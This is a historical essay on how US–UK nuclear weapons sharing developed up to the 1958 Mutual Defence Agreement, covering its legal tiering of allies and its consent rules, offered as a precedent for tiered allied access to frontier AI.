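# The 1958 US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement as a precedent for sharing frontier AI among allies

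## Background: how nuclear sharing between the United States and Britain began and stopped

Under the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement of 3 July 1958, the United States shares nuclear weapons design with Britain. It offered no other ally those terms in 1958. Whether a similar ranking of allies could govern access to advanced AI is now a practical question, especially since an American restriction on AI models in June 2026. Few authors have compared the two cases in detail.

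A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Under tiered access, a supplier gives some allies more of these than others.

Nuclear sharing between the United States and Britain began well before the 1958 agreement, and for most of that time the British were asking for a sharing arrangement they believed they already had.

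### Wartime promises

Britain was the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb, as Andrew Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigré physicists at Birmingham University, worked out that a moderate amount of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. By September 1941 Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted a scientific committee's advice to build one. Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British, who thought they were ahead, showed no enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had also warned in the summer of 1941 against leaving the work to the Americans, saying that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

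A year later the positions had reversed. The Americans were setting up the Manhattan Project, while Britain had neither the steel nor the skilled men for even a pilot enrichment plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill in July 1942 that British research was "a dwindling asset". Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, estimated that the United States was doing ninety per cent of the work and saw no reason for it to share more than it had to. By early 1943 the Americans had stopped sending information altogether.

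Roosevelt and Churchill resolved this at Quebec on 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, to use it against anyone else only with each other's consent, and to pass information to third parties only by mutual consent (*Quebec Agreement*, 1943, reproduced by Atomic Archive). The last promise is an early case of third-party consent, the rule that a recipient may not pass on what it has received without the supplier's permission. In return for American help, Churchill let the president set the terms for any British commercial use of atomic energy after the war.

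The two leaders also set rules on who could share what information. American, British and Canadian members of a new Combined Policy Committee could discuss everything with one another and with their immediate advisers. Scientists could talk freely to counterparts in the same section of the field. The committee would approve special arrangements case by case for sharing information on the design and running of large plants, where the American lead was greatest. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the vagueness of these rules to withhold a good deal from the British.

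Both consent rules had some effect during the war. On 4 July 1945 Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. In 1944 the Americans discovered that Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in exchange for French reactor patents. The United States and Canada objected that this violated the Quebec Agreement, and Britain broke its promise to France.

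The Quebec Agreement was a wartime bargain, though, and Churchill wanted an arrangement for after the war. On 19 September 1944, he and Roosevelt met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and recorded one in an aide-mémoire, a short note of their conversation. They agreed that military and commercial cooperation would continue after the war with Japan until both governments agreed to end it.

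Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. When the British raised the note in the Combined Policy Committee that June, the Americans could not find their copy. Stimson asked the British for one, and in July Churchill enclosed a photostat, flown out by a trusted officer, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Groves still doubted that it was genuine. The American copy turned up many years later in the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone had thought that "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, referred to boiler tubes.

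A British official noted on London's copy of the accord that Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, had received a copy to hand to Cherwell, so Brown slightly overstates the secrecy in writing that Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government. Even so, the promise ended with Roosevelt's presidency. Congress had never seen or voted on the note, and nothing obliged Truman to honour a private understanding that most of his officials had never heard of.

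Truman made his own promise on 16 November 1945, when he, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within five months Truman and Attlee disagreed about what it meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later paper by the State Department's adviser on atomic affairs, R. Gordon Arneson, sets out both sides. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic work during the war and was entitled to the help it now needed. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but far less readily on information, which would benefit Britain. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science. He said that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain to build a plutonium plant,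 and that he had not signed on that understanding.

American officials also had a legal argument against replacing the wartime agreements, which had been easy to sign because they were secret. They said governments would have to register any new arrangement with the UN under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter. That publicity could have upset the talks then under way on international control of the bomb.

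### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It created a legal category called "Restricted Data", which covered both civilian and military nuclear information, and barred Americans from sharing it with any other country, including allies. The maximum penalty was death. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, this was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. From then on, nuclear sharing also needed, in practice, the consent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses of Congress.

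McMahon's original bill had offered the prospect of some scientific exchange with other countries. In February 1946, while Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Montreal. Brown illustrates the shift in mood with a small drafting change, in which the section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The legislators also did not know about the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt had kept from them. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

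The British government had begun to plan for plutonium production in September 1945 and now had to decide whether to build a weapon. At a ministerial meeting on 25 October 1946, Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the President of the Board of Trade, objected that a recovering economy could not afford £30–40 million over five years for an enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, overrode them. "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it," he is supposed to have said. A British Academy chronology dates the remark to that meeting, while Brown dates it to the following January. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022) traces the quotation to Sir Michael Perrin, a former atomic energy official, who gave it on BBC television in 1982. On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five ministers, with Dalton and Cripps absent, authorised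 work on atomic weapons in strict secrecy, and Parliament heard about it sixteen months later.

Britain wanted nuclear weapons before the McMahon Act. In July 1943 Churchill's team told the Americans plainly that Britain wanted information so that it could have such weapons after the war. The Act took away the easier route by ending collaboration. According to the UK Government's own short history, the Attlee government then decided to resume an independent programme. Britain built its bomb after the American cut-off.

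The law also came too late to keep much of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons from Britain. British scientists had spent the last two years of the war working in the Manhattan Project, and four of them had led groups at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. William Penney, who later led the British weapons work, had also been there. The British still had gaps in their knowledge, notably in handling plutonium metal.

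### Uranium for information

The United States resumed negotiations because it was short of uranium. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Britain could not yet use its half, so it was stockpiling ore that the American bomb programme needed. In May 1947 the Joint Committee learned that the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, and its members pressed Truman hard to end the veto.

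The result was the Modus Vivendi of 7 January 1948, a working arrangement among the United States, Britain and Canada. Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. The United States took all the ore produced in the Congo for two years, plus 250 tons already on its way to Britain, and secured a steep reduction in a British stockpile of about 3,200 tons. In exchange, Britain got access to information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed.

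Two weeks later, Robert Lovett (1948) told the Joint Committee, in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, that the pattern of information exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the United States stood to learn more than it gave. Any exchange would have to promote American national security. The British had arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship any of their ore. They went home halfway through the talks and came back ready to give way, after the Americans had argued that no Western country would be safe if American bomb production faltered.

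Britain gave up the veto and the ore, both of which Washington badly wanted, in exchange for information that the Americans could and did ration. Looking back from about 1953, Arneson conceded that the United States had been more restrictive than Britain would have liked, and attributed this to the McMahon Act.

Like its predecessors, the deal was informal. It was a minute of a committee meeting, which Lovett saw as an advantage because the Senate did not have to approve it. In October 1949, a British MP asked what atomic agreements existed with the United States and Canada. The minister replied that there were no formal ones, only arrangements that the Combined Policy Committee made from time to time (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 October 1949 vol 468 c64W*, 1949).

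### The offer of 1949

American officials still preferred that Britain not make bombs at all. *Bomb offer exposed* (Denison 1992) describes a British record from February 1949 in which General Sir William Morgan, head of the British Army Staff in Washington, passed on a proposal from General Dwight Eisenhower, then head of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Eisenhower suggested that Britain might abandon its atomic energy programme in return for a number of bombs. The Pentagon feared that a Soviet army could overrun Britain and capture its atomic secrets. Nicholas Wheeler, a historian Denison interviewed, was surprised that the Americans seemed willing to let Britain have bombs for its own aircraft and targets. Another, John Simpson, doubted that Eisenhower could have carried out the offer, given the law Congress had passed.

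A fuller version followed that autumn, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb. Britain wanted both cooperation and its own complete production line, from ore to finished weapon, even if it made only a few weapons. On 2 December Carroll Wilson, the general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission, explained why the Americans disagreed. *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee (Arneson)*, a letter to the British side, records his argument that a good British scientist would add more to Western strength in the United States than at home, because the Americans already had a large body of weapons knowledge and large factories. Wilson said key British and Canadian scientists should join the American programme. The British weapons effort would then shrink for some years, though Britain might still make some components.

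This was hard to fault as an argument about efficiency. Britain would also have had bombs well before its own target date of late 1952, although most would have stayed in North America until a war. On 12 December diplomats were telling reporters that Britain and Canada would accept, according to a wire story in Papers Past, *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*. The diplomats were wrong, and British officials replied that a first-class power could not depend on others for "weapons of this supreme importance". John Kent, the historian who found the February record, interpreted the refusal of Eisenhower's offer in much the same way, as a refusal to admit dependence.

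By 1949 Britain could have had nuclear weapons without building them, but it refused because its ministers wanted a bomb that nobody else could withhold. Exclusion therefore does not fully explain why Britain built its own, although after Hyde Park and the McMahon Act ministers had some reason to value that independence highly.

Britain made a counter-offer to limit its own programme in return for American bombs, but it had little chance in Washington. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper of the Joint Committee had already called that summer's proposals for wider sharing basically wrong, according to minutes from the Office of the Historian. In a September poll, 72 per cent of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England. Then, on 2 February 1950, British police arrested Klaus Fuchs.

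### What the spy cases did

Fuchs's spying was especially damaging to the British case. He had worked at Los Alamos and then headed theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and he confessed to passing the Soviet Union material on both fission and thermonuclear bombs. The talks stopped at once. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, recalled that they went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time".

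Historians differ on how much Fuchs's confession changed. Brown holds that it ended the Modus Vivendi. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020) says the case suspended the three-country talks but left the fundamentals of atomic cooperation alone. Arneson's paper supports the second reading, at least on whether the Modus Vivendi survived, since he described it as still in force several years later, with uranium allocations and some exchange of information continuing. The Fuchs case did, however, end the prospect of a better arrangement.

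Bruno Pontecorvo, another Harwell physicist, defected to the Soviet Union in October 1950. Donald Maclean defected in 1951, which was especially awkward because he had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington. He had also attended the Modus Vivendi negotiations; the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) list him in the secretariat. When Britain later released Nunn May early, American officials took it as one more sign that the British were soft on communism.

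American reluctance to share dates from 1942, before any of these men had come to light. But their exposure gave opponents of sharing an argument that was very hard to answer, and in time it created a bureaucratic obstacle too. In October 1951 Congress allowed certain Restricted Data to be shared with other nations, under conditions set out in *Public Law 235* (1951). But by late 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission had dropped a batch of papers on sharing because it could not certify that British security was adequate, according to a Commission memorandum in an online archive run by the advocacy group ICAAD.

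Attlee had meanwhile tried once more to get a promise on the use of the bomb. He flew to Washington in December 1950, after Truman had referred in passing to atomic weapons in Korea. Truman assured him that he would not use them without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, according to the notes of Philip Jessup, an American diplomat, because writing down a man's word did not make it any better. Roosevelt's word had not held even with a written note, but Jessup recorded no objection from Attlee, only his thanks.

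### A British bomb and a narrow opening

Britain exploded its first atomic device off Western Australia on 3 October 1952 and became the third nuclear power. British ministers had hoped that a successful test would persuade the United States to resume nuclear sharing, but it was not enough by itself. Less than a month later, the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device, and the Joint Committee saw little to gain from a partner several years behind.

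Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and was far more sympathetic. He called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and told Congress that it was obsolete. In Bermuda that December, he and Churchill, who was prime minister again, discussed giving Britain American bombs in wartime. The law was an obstacle even to this, because British aircraft could not carry an American bomb unless the British knew its weight, its dimensions and how it fell, all of which was Restricted Data.

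The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened the rule without reversing it. The clause reproduced in US Congress' *Policy of Commission* still barred exchange with other nations except where the Act authorised it. An agreement with Britain under the new Act followed on 15 June 1955. It let the British learn enough to plan for and carry American weapons, but not how to design a weapon.

Even a president willing to share nuclear technology had little room to do so. On 13 June 1956 the two governments agreed on the transfer of submarine reactor technology to Britain, which would have saved it millions of pounds in research. Members of the Joint Committee questioned whether the 1954 Act permitted the transfer and whether Britain met the security standards in the 1955 agreement. With a presidential election months away, Eisenhower withdrew the offer.

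Relations fell to their lowest point since the war that autumn, when Washington refused to support the British and French attack on Egypt during the Suez crisis, but they recovered quickly. In March 1957 Eisenhower returned to Bermuda to meet the new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and they discussed basing American missiles in Britain and, once again, submarine reactors. Britain by then had a small stock of atomic bombs, fourteen in 1956, and its Cabinet had decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb as well. It still had no access to American weapons design, and no president could grant it until Congress changed the law in 1958.

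## Why Congress reopened sharing in 1958, and for Britain alone

By the autumn of 1957 Eisenhower had wanted to share more with Britain for almost five years but had achieved little. Most of the resistance came from Congress, where the Joint Committee's objections had led him to give up the submarine reactor deal in 1956. By July 1958 the same committee had written a law that allowed Britain to see American weapons designs.

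### Sputnik, Windscale and the Washington talks

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. According to NASA, the Eisenhower administration had expected a launch and had considered how the public might react, but the extent of the alarm surprised officials. Americans had assumed that their lead in technology kept them safe. At Eisenhower's press conference on 9 October (*The President's News Conference*, 1957), the first reporter to speak said that the Soviets had launched a satellite and also claimed to have fired an intercontinental missile, neither of which the United States had done, and asked the president what he was going to do about it.

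Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, was in London that day on his way home from a conference in Vienna, and saw Macmillan twice. On 10 October Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower and to John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State. He asked Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?" and suggested that the two countries pool more of their efforts.

It is hard to say who first proposed that Macmillan come to Washington. Sir Harold Caccia, the British ambassador there, had suggested the letter. Everett Holles credited Strauss with proposing the trip in a 1957 exchange with a CBS reporter, which appears online as Holles and Downs (2015), but Holles was Strauss's assistant and hardly a neutral witness. Brown seems to place Strauss's stop in London after the letter, but the State Department's *Editorial Note* gives the date as the day before it. Strauss had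 opposed the British proposals of 1949, so his interest was a good sign for London, whoever first thought of the trip.

Eisenhower replied on 11 October, in *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, that he had long been "an earnest advocate of closer ties". The only one of Macmillan's suggestions he took up specifically concerned pre-emptive buying by the Soviet Union. A few days later, in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, Macmillan discussed how to explain a sudden visit. He considered citing a lecture or a university degree, but decided that any such pretext would be "pretty transparent" and proposed simply announcing that the two men were resuming the talks they had begun in Bermuda.

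Meanwhile, a reactor had caught fire on 10 October at Windscale, the site in north-west England that made plutonium for British bombs. Macmillan feared that the accident would reflect badly on British expertise and give American opponents of sharing an argument against it. He ordered officials to destroy the extra copies of the report on the fire, and the printers to destroy their type. He may have worried too much. When Eisenhower and Dulles met on 22 October to prepare for his visit, they did not mention the fire, at least in the declassified parts of the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

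They talked instead about the other allies. Dulles said that the British wanted to stress their special relationship with the United States, while the Americans needed to show concern for every ally. NATO governments felt more and more dependent on nuclear weapons, yet they were remote from decisions about them. Eisenhower thought the British agenda aimed at "a formally recognized two-country relationship" that could later take in others. He asked whether they could present this favorably by saying that the only two countries in the alliance with atomic weapons were meeting to see how to help the rest. Dulles advised him not to dwell on the monopoly. They agreed to announce that they would ask Congress to change the law.

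The talks ran from 23 to 25 October, and Macmillan sensed at once how badly Sputnik had shaken his hosts. On the second day the two leaders told their senior aides to begin pooling atomic and rocket resources, as The Harvard Crimson's *America Britain to Pool Atomic Rocket* (1957) reported. They set up two study groups. In one, Donald Quarles, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Sir Richard Powell, the top civil servant at the British Ministry of Defence, handled the basing of American missiles in Britain. In the other, Strauss and Sir Edwin Plowden, who ran the UK Atomic Energy Authority, handled the exchange of nuclear information.

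On the last day of their talks, Eisenhower and Macmillan approved a communiqué and initialled a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum and its enclosures were still secret when the State Department published its record of the meeting, *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957). Eisenhower wanted the telegrams to allied capitals to stress that the two governments were trying "to be of service to all our allies". On 29 October the British government told the House of Commons that the president would ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act "as may be necessary and desirable" (Hansard, 1957).

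### A British hydrogen bomb

On 8 November, two weeks after the talks ended, Britain carried out its first successful hydrogen bomb test, Grapple X, at Christmas Island in the Pacific. Earlier tests in the series had been disappointing. The United States also claimed the island but had let Britain use it.

Grapple X came after Eisenhower had promised to go to Congress, but it helped the administration make its case to a committee that had seen little to gain from a partner several years behind. Britain tested another design in April 1958, while Congress was still working on the law, and this time fusion produced most of the yield.

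British negotiators wanted the data that British bombers needed to carry American bombs, including the sequences for fusing and firing them, their safety features and the procedures for handling them in flight. With that data, British engineers could also fit American warheads to Blue Streak, a missile that Britain was developing. Britain would save millions of pounds. It might also avoid a political row at home, since without American help it might have to go on testing nuclear weapons while other countries observed a moratorium.

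American officials did not agree on what to share. Strauss doubted that the Joint Committee would accept any proposal to hand over hydrogen bomb secrets. He advised drafting the amendments vaguely enough to give the president the authority he needed without alarming the committee.

### How the Joint Committee rewrote the request

Eisenhower met congressional leaders on 3 December 1957 and asked for more discretion to cooperate with all the NATO allies. This went much further than the British request, and it followed from what Dulles had said in October. If allied governments felt shut out of the weapons that protected them, a privilege for Britain would make that feeling worse. Dulles had also told the president that progress on a NATO stockpile of atomic weapons was "quite essential", according to the State Department record of 22 October.

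Carl Durham, the Joint Committee's chairman, backed the president. Senator Clinton Anderson opposed the president outright but won little support. On 27 January 1958 Strauss sent Durham the administration's proposed amendments, and a subcommittee under Senator John Pastore held hearings from 29 to 31 January.

The administration began negotiating with the British while the bill was still before Congress. Eisenhower told Christian Herter, the Under Secretary of State, that they should aim to finish by 15 June instead of 1 July "or we may get in trouble". Herter replied that they had to be careful not to let word get out that negotiations had begun, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*. Both men evidently thought that the committee could still stop them.

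The committee did not block the administration's request, but it replaced the draft with its own bill, which the Senate report in U.S. Congress' *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958) calls "an original committee bill". The text the House passed on 19 June limited exchanges of weapons data to nations that had already made substantial progress in the field.

The limit almost certainly came from the Joint Committee, not the House floor. Macmillan was back in Washington from 9 to 11 June, more than a week before the House voted. Dale's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that during that visit Dulles called the amendments the committee had reported out satisfactory "though not quite what we had wanted". The published extract does not include his reasons, but the president had asked for discretion over all of NATO and had just received it over only one ally for weapons design.

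Congress passed the bill on 30 June, and Eisenhower signed it on 2 July. Dulles and Lord Hood, the British minister in Washington, signed the 1958 agreement the next day. The agreement also had to go to Congress, which approved it on 30 July, and it took effect on 4 August.

### What the law allowed, and to whom

The substantial progress test is still in force, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The president may authorise an exchange of Restricted Data on atomic weapons with another nation only if that nation "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" and the exchange is "necessary to improve its atomic weapon design, development, or fabrication capability".

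Three more conditions apply. The president must determine that the exchange will promote American defence and security without putting them at unreasonable risk. The other nation must be making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence under an international arrangement. The two governments must also have a formal agreement for cooperation. The defence conditions matter because the Soviet Union had also made plenty of progress in developing atomic weapons.

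In the 1958 amendments (Public Law 85-479), Congress applied the substantial progress test to non-nuclear parts of weapons as well, but not to most other kinds of military sharing. This created a ranking of allies, although the law named none of them.

| What the United States could share | Who could receive it |
|---|---|
| Civil nuclear data, with nothing on weapons design | A nation with an agreement for cooperation |
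| Data for defence planning, training, assessing enemies and making delivery systems compatible | An ally contributing to mutual defence, or a regional defence organisation |
| Data on military reactors | An ally contributing to mutual defence |
| Data on the design and manufacture of weapons, and non-nuclear weapon parts | An ally contributing to mutual defence that had also made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons |

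The change in the second row was a real gain for the NATO allies. The 1954 Act barred the Department of Defense from giving them data that would reveal important information about the design or manufacture of a weapon's nuclear components. In 1958 Congress removed that prohibition and let the department share design information needed for planning, training or compatible delivery systems. The administration negotiated agreements with Australia, Canada and NATO as well as with Britain. American weapons had to stay in American custody except in wartime.

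Only Britain qualified for the last row. It had put its first atomic bombs into service in 1953, ran its own plants for making plutonium and enriching uranium, and had now tested hydrogen bombs. No other American ally had exploded a nuclear device, though France was working on one. The clause set no minimum number of tests or weapons, so the president and the Joint Committee had some room to interpret it, but in July 1958 no country was a borderline case.

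### How the objections fared

At the January hearings, members of the subcommittee pressed Quarles and Major General Herbert Loper, who handled atomic affairs at the Pentagon, about the spread of nuclear weapons. The substantial progress test was a fairly good answer, because giving weapons designs only to a country that already made weapons would not add to the number of nuclear powers, at least not directly.

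Doubts about British security had been the strongest argument against sharing since 1946. In 1958 that argument stopped being persuasive, without Britain having to prove that it had become better at catching spies. The Soviet Union now appeared to be ahead, so it would learn less from a British leak. Britain had also shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb without American help, which made it harder to argue that the secret was America's to protect.

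Dulles's worry about the other allies was addressed much less fully. Eisenhower was careful about appearances from the start. In his *Statement by the President on the Forthcoming Visit of Prime Minister Macmillan*, on 17 October 1957, he welcomed "an old and trusted friend" and said he hoped to hold similar discussions with other leaders soon. NATO did get planning and training data. But the Joint Committee overrode Dulles on the main point by setting a test that created the two-country arrangement he had wanted to avoid.

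Macmillan later played down the damage. In talks with the Americans in December 1962, according to a record at the National Security Archive (1962), he said he thought the main allies understood the relationship as "a kind of founder company". He had an interest in saying so, and the French had by then gone ahead with their own bomb.

The Joint Committee objected to the price terms of the proposed exchange of materials, under which the United States would pay $30 a gram for plutonium that cost Britain $12 a gram to make. As a concession to the committee, the Atomic Energy Commission would set the price that Britain paid for American enriched uranium, the other half of the trade.

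### Explaining the reversal

Sputnik probably did the most to change American policy, mainly through its effect on Congress. Eisenhower already favoured sharing more with Britain. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, he told Churchill in Bermuda in December 1953 that he sympathised with the British case but that American law limited what he could share. In *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*, he later agreed heartily with Anthony Eden, Macmillan's predecessor, that the world should see how closely the two countries worked together on military atomic matters, but he warned of sensitive issues in American politics and in relations with others.

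President Eisenhower's views were much the same in 1953, 1956 and 1957, but the Joint Committee gave way only in part in 1954 and balked in 1956. Three weeks after Sputnik, Eisenhower felt able to promise a change in the law, and he got most of it. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission told Eisenhower that the Commission had favoured a "measured" approach but that Congress seemed ready "to go all the way".

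Britain alone benefited because Congress limited sharing to allies that had already built nuclear weapons, a condition Britain could not have met without its own programme. Alarm over Sputnik does not explain that limit, since Congress could have responded by giving the president the authority he had asked for, which was to share with any NATO ally.

Britain's hydrogen bomb probably mattered less than British ministers liked to think. Britain had been making atomic bombs for more than four years and arguably met the wording of the legal test without it. Admiration for particular British designs did not move Congress either, because American weapons scientists did not see them until late August 1958, almost two months after Eisenhower had signed the law. The designs then impressed them, and Macmillan wrote in his diary that the Americans had "thought interchange of information would be all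 give." Grapple X did make it much harder to argue that Britain was years behind, and harder still to argue that refusing to share would keep the hydrogen bomb out of British hands.

The United States wanted to base Thor missiles in Britain, from where they could reach the Soviet Union, but it did not need to offer warhead designs in return. Eisenhower had already raised the basing of missiles in March 1957, and Macmillan's government was keen to have them, partly as proof that the quarrel over Suez was over. The timing is still consistent with the view that Washington shared designs to secure the bases. After Sputnik the administration was under great public pressure to deploy missiles like Thor. Dulles said on 22 October that it was time to conclude the missile agreement with Britain and then extend it to other countries, and officials drew up a formal agreement on 17 December.

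Informal bargains of this kind did happen. Macmillan said in 1962 that Eisenhower had wanted a submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland in return for Skybolt, an American missile promised to Britain. If the two leaders made a similar bargain in October 1957, it may be in the memorandum they initialled. Without that text, the bases look like little more than a reason for Washington to keep Britain content.

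Personal ties are the hardest of these causes to measure. Eisenhower and Macmillan had been friends since the war, and Macmillan addressed him as "Dear Friend". But Eisenhower and Churchill had also been wartime partners, and little came of that after 1953. Plowden's friendship with Strauss may have counted for more. Strauss ran the agency that held the secrets and had to present the case to the Joint Committee, and Brown notes that he had consistently been less willing to share than the president. Working with Plowden persuaded him, and in June 1958 Macmillan singled Strauss out for thanks. At lower levels, nuclear scientists and defence and intelligence officials in both countries wanted the exchange and helped work out what it would contain. Once Sputnik had made the law possible, personal ties probably helped it pass faster, and perhaps in a more generous form.

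### A reward for having built the bomb

The substantial progress test kept American designs from countries without nuclear weapons, but it also could reward them for building a bomb without American help. A government that did so might in time receive the designs, while one that gave up the idea of its own weapons to please Washington would receive only planning data and training.

British leaders had acted on much the same logic before any such test existed. In December 1953 Churchill told Eisenhower that Britain had no intention of developing hydrogen bombs, because the Royal Air Force thought atomic bombs would be enough for most of its targets. Seven months later his Cabinet decided to build them. Sir Rhoderick McGrigor, then First Sea Lord, the head of the Royal Navy, recalled that Britain had to be able to make the weapon so that "she could claim membership of the Allied H-Club". Ministers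 and their advisers hoped the bomb would restore the special relationship with the United States and, with it, some influence over American defence policy. Macmillan, too, was determined, in the National Security Archive's words, to "stay in the nuclear club".

Winning American cooperation was only one of Britain's motives for building a hydrogen bomb. The committee of ministers that considered the question in June 1954 had the wider ambition of keeping "a powerful influence in the counsels of the world". Brown stresses that British leaders feared both superpowers, and saw the bomb as a way to restrain the United States as well as deter the Soviet Union. Britain also faced a deadline, because Washington was considering a moratorium on tests that would leave Britain permanently behind if it began before Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain might well have built the weapon even if nobody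 had expected it to impress the Americans.

Another government could still have concluded from the British record that the United States would share more with a country once it had built weapons itself. When Britain asked for full cooperation in 1945 and 1949, it had no bomb, and the Americans either refused or offered terms under which it would largely give up making one. Britain got the limited agreement of 1955 after testing an atomic bomb in 1952, and the law of 1958 after testing a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Sputnik explains much of the 1958 change, but a foreign ministry looking at the dates could easily miss that, especially since the new law itself made sharing depend on a country's progress in developing weapons.

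The strength of the incentive depends on how much a country had to spend to qualify. Britain took eleven years from Attlee's decision to the 1958 agreement, and in that time it built reactors, an enrichment plant, a weapons laboratory and a bomber force. John Corner, a senior physicist in the British programme, estimated that its scientists gained about two years of knowledge from their first meetings with the Americans. That gain would not have justified the programme by itself, but to a government that already wanted a bomb for other reasons, the prospect of American help was another reason to finish it.

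## What the agreement permits and how information is exchanged

Britain now qualified for weapons data under American law, and the 1958 agreement set the terms for receiving them. The agreement has twelve articles and is printed in full in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959). Its preamble repeats the substantial progress test and states that both countries have met it. The articles contain many promises to share, but nearly all depend on a later decision by the government that holds the information or material.

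### What each government may share, and who decides

Under the general rule in Article I, each government "will" exchange information and transfer materials and equipment while both belong to an international defence arrangement and contribute substantially to it. The sharing government must also determine that doing so will promote its own security and will not put it at unreasonable risk. American law already required the president to make that judgment, and the agreement lets Britain make the same judgment about its own secrets.

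Article II has separate rules for two kinds of classified information. For the first, the governments jointly decide what information is necessary for defence planning, training, assessing enemies' capabilities, making delivery systems compatible with the weapons they carry, and work on military reactors. Congress had already opened much the same subjects to allies without nuclear weapons.

For other information about atomic weapons, including how to design and make them, the supplier alone decides, after consulting the recipient, whether the information is necessary to improve the recipient's ability to design, develop and make weapons. British scientists could ask for an American design and explain why they needed it, but if American officials disagreed, Britain could not appeal. Since 2024 the agreement has stated explicitly that the two governments settle disagreements by consultation,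 with no outside procedure.

Under Article III the United States agreed to let an American company sell Britain one complete submarine reactor plant and to supply fuel for it for ten years. Britain accepted liability for any damage after the plant left the United States. Under Article IV neither government guarantees that what it shares is accurate or complete, and the recipient uses it at its own risk. A country that receives a weapon design on those terms needs scientists who can check it, and Britain had such scientists in 1958.

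### No finished weapons and no promise of defence

Article V bars both governments from transferring atomic weapons under the agreement. The definition of an atomic weapon excludes the means of carrying it if that is a separate part, so a missile without its warhead does not count as one. Each government may use what it receives only for defence plans "in the mutual interests of the two countries".

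The Mutual Defence Agreement helps the United States and Britain build and maintain nuclear weapons. Despite its name, it does not commit either country to defend the other, or even require the United States to consult Britain if Britain is attacked. Article I is written on the assumption that the two countries have made a defence commitment elsewhere, as they had in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO. The agreement leaves each country to decide for itself when to use nuclear weapons, and it did not restore the veto over American use of the bomb that Britain had given up in 1948.

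### Security and third-party consent

American officials had doubted British security for more than a decade before the agreement. Article VI requires both governments to fully protect what they receive and to keep their security standards at least as high as they were when the agreement took effect. The supplying government can also specify which categories of people may see its information and how widely the recipient may distribute it, so the United States has a say in which British officials and scientists handle American secrets.

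The rule of third-party consent in Article VII covers international organisations as well as other countries. The original text made an exception only for information that the supplier had already given to the same country. Otherwise, both governments remain free to cooperate on defence with anyone.

The governments made this rule stricter in May 1959. Under the UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (1959), besides giving permission, the supplier now had to confirm that it had met every requirement of its own law for sharing the item directly with the third country. In effect, the American ranking of allies now also applied to Britain's dealings with them. If the substantial progress test stopped the United States from giving France a design, Britain could not give France that design either, even if the president approved. The rule later limited Anglo-French nuclear work.

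The 1959 amendment added an exception for nuclear material. If American and British material have been mixed and can't be told apart, Britain may pass some on as long as it keeps an equal amount. The agreement has no such exception for information, although knowledge is much harder to keep separate than plutonium. A British physicist who has studied American designs for ten years may not be able to say which of his ideas are purely British, and the agreement contains no test for deciding.

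Under the agreement, if the British government owns an invention that draws on classified American information, it must transfer the American rights to the United States but keeps a free licence for its own governmental purposes. It must also give the US government a free licence to use the invention elsewhere. Neither side may seek a patent on a classified invention of this kind in a third country unless both agree.

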